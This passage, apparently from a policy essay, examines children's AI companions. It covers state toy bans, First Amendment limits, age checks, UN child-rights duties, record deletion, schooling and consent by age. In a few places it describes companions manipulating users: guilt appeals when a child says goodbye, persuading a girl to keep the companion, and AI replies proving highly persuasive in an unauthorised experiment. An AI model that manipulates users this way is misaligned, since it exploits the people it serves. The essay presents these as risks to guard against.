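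The bigger weakness is that neither state has ordered any research. New York State Senate's *S. 9408* (2026), the toy bill as first introduced, included a section on an interagency study. The Assembly text of the final law contains no such section, and California's law is two sentences long apart from its definitions. When the bans expire, the legislatures may know little more than they do now. A child who turns two in January 2027 will be six when California's ban ends and seven when New York's does, so either ban will have covered all of her early childhood.

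Treating all makers alike is unfair, but a fairer rule needs a reliable way to tell them apart, which a single product test doesn't provide. A Maryland bill would have regulated AI toys, with penalties of up to $50,000 per violation, but it did not pass. California could have allowed toys that met the conditions it set for companions on phones. A short ban on AI toys for the youngest children seems defensible while states work out such conditions and pay for trials. It is harder to justify banning a toy for a fifteen-year-old who may use the same companion on her phone.

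### What the First Amendment allows

Companies may argue that these laws restrict speech. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that games are protected speech, as books are, and that a state can't create a new category of forbidden speech just for children. The law therefore had to pass strict scrutiny, and it failed for several reasons:

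1. The studies California relied on found a correlation between violent games and aggression, but did not prove that the games caused it.
2. The state left alone other things with similar effects in those studies, such as cartoons.
3. A child could still have the games if a parent bought them, which is odd if they are so dangerous.
4. Some of the parents whom the law claimed to help didn't mind the games.

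Scalia also wrote that laws of this kind "impose governmental authority, subject only to a parental veto". Justice Clarence Thomas dissented because he thought the freedom of speech had never included a right to speak to children without going through their parents.

Fourteen years later, Thomas wrote the majority opinion in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025). Texas had ordered websites with a large share of sexual material harmful to minors to check that their visitors were adults. The Court upheld the law six to three. Thomas reasoned that because states may keep such material from children, they may also require proof of age, and that the burden on adults is incidental. He therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must serve an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. Justice Elena Kagan, in dissent, would have applied strict scrutiny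 because the law burdened speech that adults have a right to see.

Courts haven't settled whether a companion's replies count as speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a boy's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat Character.AI's output as protected speech. One argument against protection is that nobody at a toy company chooses what the rabbit tells Nora about her grandmother, whereas a game's writers choose its dialogue. But the First Amendment also protects people who want to hear or read something, and Nora's parents might claim that protection for her.

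If the replies are speech, courts should still uphold the bans on sexual content after *Paxton*. They would probably also uphold a rule against claiming to be human, because states have long punished companies for deceiving customers. New York's bans on opinions and emotional appeals are much more vulnerable because they restrict what a companion may express. The state would have to show that even an opinion about a book harms a seventeen-year-old, and the evidence about children and companions is weaker than the evidence the Supreme Court found insufficient in *Brown*.

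The toy bans face the second of Scalia's objections, since the same chatbot remains legal on a tablet. The states would answer that they are regulating an unsafe product, as they do with lead paint. California's limits on time and notifications are easier to defend as product safety rules because they apply whatever the companion talks about. But California's parental controls raise the third objection, because a company could ask why a companion's memory is too dangerous for a child if a parent may switch it on. The state could reply that parents know which children can cope with it. According to the Dispute Index, it was not known as of 26 November whether any toy company or industry group would challenge New York's toy ban.

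### Proving that you aren't a child

A company can't treat children differently unless it knows which users are children, so it may have to check adults' ages as well. In New York, it may offer the twelve features only to users whose age it has checked. A seventy-year-old widower who wants a companion to remember his wife's illness must first prove that he is an adult. A company may take a user's word that they are a minor, but not that they are an adult.

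Services usually check age by inspecting an identity document or estimating age from a photograph of the face. Estimates can misclassify both children and adults. If a service has 100,000 users, a fifth of them minors, and the software misjudges 5 per cent of each group, then 1,000 children will pass as adults and 4,000 adults will have to find other proof. Documents are more accurate, but they link a name to conversations that may be more intimate than a diary, and thieves can profit from stealing them. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained identity photographs of about 70,000 users from a contractor that handled disputes over age.

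New York has tried to limit the danger of age checks. Until the attorney general's detailed rules are in force, companies must offer more than one way to check age, including one that doesn't require a government document or that keeps the user anonymous to the company. They must also delete the information immediately after the check, unless another law requires them to keep it, which will leave hackers much less to steal if companies comply.

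California requires less proof of age. Under another of its laws, the operating system or app store gives an app the user's age bracket, based on the age someone entered when setting up the device, so the companion's maker doesn't need to check identity documents. A company can also avoid checking ages by giving every user the protections meant for children, though adults who wanted a companion with a memory would then have to prove they were adults.

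This protects privacy better, but it relies on whoever set up the device. If Nora's father gave her a tablet on which he had entered his own age, the company would treat her as a forty-year-old man. The state could close that gap only by requiring checks on who was holding the tablet, perhaps with repeated face scans. The company would then have to monitor Nora, even though the state's aim was to limit what it learned about her.

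## What does the state owe children raised with and without AI companions?

The American laws of 2026 mostly restrict what companies may sell or build into a product. They don't provide a place for Nora to play away from her talking rabbit, or lessons for Felix, who is growing up without an AI companion, on how his classmates' companions work. A state could enforce all of these laws and still leave both children without something they will need as adults.

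Under the threshold right, the state and parents share the duty to provide such things. Nearly every government has accepted similar duties by treaty.

### What governments have promised

Under the United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of the Child* (1989), parents have the main responsibility for bringing up a child, and governments must help them do it. Four of its articles matter most here:

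- Article 3 contains the best-interests standard, which courts, officials and legislators must all apply.
- Article 5 requires governments to respect parents' guidance of a child, as long as it fits the child's "evolving capacities", meaning what she can understand and decide at her age.
- Article 12 gives a child who can form her own views the right to express them on everything that affects her. Adults must give those views weight according to her age and maturity.
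- Article 29 commits governments to education that develops a child's abilities and prepares her for "responsible life in a free society".

The Convention doesn't mention AI, but the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child's *General comment No. 25* (2021) explains how governments should apply it to digital technology. The committee, made up of eighteen experts who monitor the treaty, consulted 709 children in 28 countries. Its comments are influential but, unlike the treaty, don't bind governments. UNICEF's *Guidance on AI and children* sets out ten requirements based on the Convention, such as protecting children's data and preparing them for developments in AI. The third version, from 2025, added material on AI companions.

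The United States signed the Convention in 1995 but has not ratified it, so it isn't bound by these promises. The American Constitution doesn't impose these duties either. Joshua DeShaney was four when his father beat him so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. Social workers had known of the danger, but in *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution did not oblige the county to protect Joshua from his father. Given that ruling, the Constitution is very unlikely to require a county to provide Nora with a youth club. In the United States, the duties below are mostly arguments for new laws, although state constitutions do require public schools.

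### People and places without the companion

A companion would do Nora most harm if it replaced other people, so she needs regular time with them when it isn't there. The Committee says devices should not replace time with other children or parents. It also asks governments to balance digital play with "attractive alternatives in the physical locations where children live".

France comes close to meeting this duty during the school day. Since 2018 it has banned pupils up to about fifteen from using phones and other connected devices at school, with exceptions for teaching and for disabled pupils' equipment. Reykjavik gives families a yearly grant for each child to spend on after-school sports, music lessons or other organised activities.

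Such rules could hurt a lonely child. If other girls bully Nora, her companion may be the only friendly voice in her day, and taking it away at lunchtime won't give her a friend. Even if the state pays for a youth club, it can't make the other children like her. This is a good reason to begin with clubs and grants rather than bans, and to make sure that any school with a ban has an adult she can talk to. But the state should still do something, because a child who is never without her companion can't find out whether she would manage without it.

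### Leaving at eighteen

On her eighteenth birthday, Nora gains control of sixteen years of conversations that she never agreed to let a company store. She may want to delete them or move them to another company. If she keeps the companion, she will want warning before it is discontinued.

The argument for deletion is that her parents agreed to the storage on her behalf, and she can now decide for herself. The Committee says that children should be able to withdraw consent, and to delete data that a company holds unlawfully or unnecessarily. A joint statement published by 5Rights Foundation (2026), a children's rights charity, warns that children have "little visibility or control" over the systems that hold their data. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, already gives people the right, even as adults, to erase data that an online service collected from them as children.

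Deleting the record could also destroy the only evidence that an uncle abused Nora, or her only memories of a grandmother who died when she was five. An eighteen-year-old who has just quarrelled with her parents could erase all of it in one evening. A month's delay, and a copy that only she can open, would prevent most such regrets. The law also needs a rule for people who never reply when the company asks what to do with their records. The company could lock the records for a year and then delete them.

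Deleting a record doesn't remove what an AI model has already learned from it, so governments need to act before the model is trained. In the *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and the Rights of the Child* (ITU, 2025), UN agencies and other bodies called for protection against companies using children's data to train AI without consent.

If Nora likes her companion but distrusts its maker, she needs a right to transfer the record. The GDPR lets people get a copy of the data they gave a company, in a form that another service can read. Nora could take what she told her companion, but perhaps not the notes that its software wrote about her, which are a large part of why it seems to know her. A law on companions should include these notes. Companies may object that the notes reveal how their products work, but notes about Nora's fears and friends are mostly information about Nora.

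Notice before a service ends would give users time to prepare for the loss. Under a similar rule in European consumer law, a company whose update makes a digital service significantly worse must tell customers reasonably far in advance and let them cancel free of charge.

Closures are harder to regulate, because a company often closes when it has run out of money. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and auctioned its platform about seven weeks later, and no court can make a company with no money keep its servers running. A state could require companies to set money aside for this in advance. The European Union has a similar rule for tour operators, which must have insolvency cover to bring stranded holidaymakers home. The Committee's general comment does not cover closures or the transfer of records to another company, so both duties go beyond what it has asked of governments.

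### A full education without a companion

Felix, whose parents chose not to give him an AI companion, should be able to learn as much at school as his classmates do without using one. If his homework or marks depended on having a companion, he would lose part of the education that the state owes every child because of his parents' choice. An opt-out law only lets him leave the room when the class uses companions, and he also needs something worth doing in the library instead.

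The Committee says technology in schools should have an educational justification and should not undermine in-person teaching. China has a similar rule. People's Daily's *China issues guidelines to promote AI education in primary and secondary schools* (2025) reports that the education ministry's guidelines ban teachers from using generative AI as a substitute for their core teaching.

But if companions become much better at teaching children to read than a teacher with a class of twenty-five, Felix would fall behind with his workbook, and the school would be paying for a second, worse version of each lesson. The school can avoid most of this by buying the same tutor without the companion's personality or its memory of a child's home life, and giving it to Felix or to everyone. Children probably learn to read from a program because it listens and corrects them, not because it acts like a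 friend.

This answer would fail if children worked hard only for a program they saw as a friend. The state would then owe Felix the teaching in another form, such as hours with a human tutor, which could be expensive.

### Compulsory lessons about AI

Felix needs lessons about AI companions because he can't make a considered choice at eighteen about something he knows only from gossip at lunch. Nora needs them too, since she could talk to her companion for sixteen years without learning how its maker earns money. The Committee wants schools to teach digital literacy from preschool onwards, and thinks children increasingly need to understand companies' business practices and "persuasive strategies".

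Beijing has made AI lessons compulsory in its schools. Xinhua's *Beijing to introduce AI courses across primary, secondary schools* (2025), published on the Chinese government's website, reports that schools must offer at least eight class hours a year from autumn 2025, either separately or within other subjects. According to China Daily, the requirement covers more than 1,400 schools and every grade from primary to senior high.

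This rule applies only in Beijing. The Australian Government Department of Education's *China's approach to AI Education in Schools (Year 1-12)* (2025) describes a separate plan in Guangdong province, where children should have at least six hours of AI education a year in grades 1 to 4, ten hours a year in grades 5 to 9, and an hour every two weeks in grades 10 and 11. The national government announced in April 2026 that it would introduce dedicated courses more widely and aims to have AI education at every level of schooling by 2030, according to Xinhua's *China moves to bring AI into classrooms as it accelerates digital push* (2026).

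Eight class hours a year for twelve years comes to 96 hours. If Nora talks to her companion for half an hour every evening, she spends that much time with it in less than seven months. The lessons can give children some knowledge of AI, but they are unlikely to outweigh a daily habit.

Felix's parents might fear that a compulsory course will teach him to want what they have refused him. They would have some grounds for this in China, where the government is not neutral about AI because it wants a large AI industry and sees AI education as a way to produce innovative talent. The national goals include getting young children interested in AI and teaching older ones about its place in national strategy, though they also cover misinformation and ethics.

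Article 29 suggests a better aim, because it concerns the child's own development and her life in a free society. Pupils should hear the best reasons both for having a companion and for living without one, and people who don't work for AI companies should help write the lessons. If the course meets this standard, parents shouldn't be able to withdraw a child from all of it. If they could, Felix could reach eighteen and be free to choose a companion without being able to judge one. American parents with religious objections might still win an exemption from lessons that pressed children to accept a particular view of friendship.

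### Teaching about a relationship without requiring one

Schools already teach children about religion without making them practise it. In *Abington v. Schempp* (1963), the US Supreme Court barred public schools from holding Bible readings as a religious exercise, but said they could teach about the Bible and the history of religion. Similarly, a child can learn how an AI companion stores memories without confiding in one.

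China's guidelines partly separate teaching children about AI from letting them use it. They encourage AI education in primary schools but, as People's Daily reports, prohibit primary pupils from using open-ended content generation on their own. Eight-year-olds don't need a chatbot to follow a teacher's explanation of how a machine learns to recognise cats.

The line is less clear when pupils build something that talks. China Daily's *Beijing launches AI curriculum to empower students* describes sixth-graders who made an AI agent that converses as Qian Xuesen, the pioneer of China's space programme. They talked with an imitation of a person, but helping to make it probably taught them more about companions than a lecture would. The exercise would be different if each pupil kept the agent all year and told it about quarrels at home.

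A system's label doesn't settle the matter either. The Australian Government Department of Education illustrates the Chinese guidelines with a "learning companion" that is really a tutor: it finds a pupil's weak points and plans practice. The same list of permitted uses includes supporting pupils' mental health, and that support could easily become a relationship. A lesson has gone too far if a pupil must use a system that remembers his private life from week to week, or confide in it to get a good mark.

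Schools can teach children about the appeal of companions even if they have never had one, just as they teach teenagers about gambling addiction without letting them gamble. Lessons can't reproduce the part of the appeal that takes months to develop, but a teacher could talk to a companion in front of the class, try to say goodbye, and ask the pupils what they notice about its answer. Felix would learn to recognise a guilt appeal, and no company would have a record of him.

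### Children who need a companion

The disabled boy whose carers keep changing could fall below the threshold if his parents can't afford a companion. Article 23 of the Convention requires governments to help disabled children as their resources allow, free of charge whenever possible. American special-education law already requires schools to provide a device free if a disabled child needs it for his education.

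New York has gone further for older people. Huntington notes that its Office for the Aging gives them free AI companions. A pilot with 900 devices became a permanent programme with $700,000 in the state budget. If the budget covers about as many devices as the pilot did, each costs less than $800, roughly the cost of a week of a carer's time.

That low price is also a reason for caution, because a county that can buy the boy a companion for $800 may stop trying to find him a carer who stays. He probably most needs a person who knows him, and a device that briefs new carers could make constant changes of staff seem acceptable. The state should therefore pay for the companion in addition to care, and review whether his care has got worse since the companion arrived. The state would also hold, or pay a company to hold, an intimate record of a child who can't easily object. Before providing the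 companion, New York would have to change its companion law, which restricts the memory that makes the device useful to him.

The state doesn't owe every child a companion merely because some children benefit from one. If a companion gave Felix's richer classmates slightly better marks, he would have a complaint about fairness, but the school could address it with ordinary tutoring. The case for public provision is strongest when a child can't reach the threshold in any other reasonable way.

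### Research that lasts longer than a product

Many children already use AI while researchers are still working out what to measure. UNICEF (2026) estimates from data on ten countries that at least 20 million children have used it, and that more than 2 million turn to it for advice about things that worry them. Companies could study their own users, but they have little reason to publish bad results or pay for a twenty-year study. The Committee says governments should make sure that research on children's digital lives is well funded and available to the public.

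The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development Study in the United States shows how to do this. Since 2016, researchers funded by the National Institutes of Health have followed nearly 12,000 children from the age of nine or ten. A study of lifelong companions would have to start much earlier and seek out families who use them. If it recruited 12,000 babies at random and 2 per cent of them got a companion, it would include only 240 children like Nora.

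By the time those children were twenty, their first companions would be long out of date. The study would still be worthwhile if researchers recorded which features each companion had, such as memory or unprompted messages, because features may outlast any one model. They could publish results every two or three years on whether the children had close friends and could make decisions alone. They wouldn't need to read the children's conversations, so they wouldn't create another copy of the record Nora may want to delete.

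### A say that grows with age

A child gradually becomes able to judge a companion for herself, and her say should grow with that ability. Digital Watch's *UNICEF warns of AI risks to child online safety* reports that since May 2026, Vietnam, for example, has required consent from both the child and the parents before anyone discloses personal information about a child aged seven or older. The Committee similarly expects consent to come from the child or the parent, depending on the child's age and capacity. The ITU statement mentions only consent from parents or other caregivers, which would give older children no more say than younger ones.

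For AI companions, a law might divide decisions roughly like this:

| Age | The child's say |
|---|---|
| Under 7 | Parents decide, and watch whether she enjoys the companion or avoids it |
| 7–12 | Parents ask her before they introduce or remove a companion, but still decide |
| 13–15 | She can stop using a companion; starting with one needs her parents' agreement as well as hers |
| 16–17 | She can normally decide for herself, unless there is a serious risk to her |

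Age limits on AI companions would be wrong for some children, because children of the same age differ in maturity. English medical law is more flexible. In *Gillick* (1985), the House of Lords held that a child under sixteen can consent to treatment if she understands it well enough. A doctor can judge a child's understanding in a consultation, but a company with a million young users can't assess each of them this way, so a law on companions probably needs fixed ages with exceptions.

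A company could also use the child's say to bypass her parents. Vosloo and Aptel describe an unauthorised experiment in which personalised AI replies on a debating forum were three to six times more persuasive than people's replies. The experiment did not involve children, but a companion personalised to a girl over ten years might be very good at persuading her to keep it. Adults should therefore ask for her opinion while the companion is switched off and check whether she can explain it in her own words.

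### A fourteen-year-old who disagrees

Suppose Nora, at fourteen, wants to stop using her AI companion. She has learned at school how much data the company stores, and the companion now makes her uneasy. Her parents want her to keep it because it calms her down and would alert them if she talked about suicide.

The state should back Nora. Parents can make a reluctant child practise the piano because she may still learn to play it, but it is hard to see what she gains from a friendship she doesn't want. Every further conversation would also add to a record she objects to. The company should stop the conversations and the storage as soon as she asks. It could erase the old record after a month or, if her parents object, seal it from everyone until she is eighteen.

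Her parents' worry about suicide should be taken seriously, but a doctor or school counsellor can usually address it without the companion. The decision is harder if the companion is part of a treatment, for example if it helps her speak after a brain injury. English courts have sometimes overruled young people who refuse treatment. In 1992 the Court of Appeal allowed doctors to treat a sixteen-year-old with anorexia against her wishes because her life was in danger. An ordinary companion has no proven benefit of that kind, so Nora's refusal should normally be enough.

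Suppose Felix, at fourteen, wants a companion, and his parents refuse because of their church's teaching on friendship. Under Article 12, his parents and any official involved should listen to him, but he has no veto. Under Article 14, the state should also respect his parents' religious guidance, provided it fits what he can now understand. An American court would not have to apply either article, though Justice Douglas would have wanted to hear from Felix.

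The state should not normally order parents to give a companion to a child who wants one. The child can start later, and in the meantime can learn about companions at school and see friends. A child who wants to stop using a companion needs more support from the state, because the privacy lost by continuing can't be recovered. English courts have done the reverse in medical cases, giving a young person's consent more weight than a refusal, because they could presume that the treatment would help.

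Felix's parents still owe him more than a refusal. Some of the children the Committee consulted wanted more support from parents they found punitive or too restrictive, and the Committee recommends "mutual empathy and respect, over prohibition or control". It also says that children shouldn't need a parent's consent to use online counselling, so Felix should be able to write to a trained counsellor about the dispute without telling his parents. A companion company could not use this exception by calling its product a counsellor, because the Committee expects trained people to provide such services under official oversight.

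If the refusal has left Felix without friends, or his parents also refuse the AI he needs for schoolwork, the school should step in. It could begin by arranging for the family to meet someone both sides trust, and by offering Felix the tools he needs during school hours. It might also introduce him to another pupil who has no AI companion, so that they can spend breaks together. If that fails and he is still isolated a year later, his parents' objection should no longer be enough to prevent a supervised trial of a companion.
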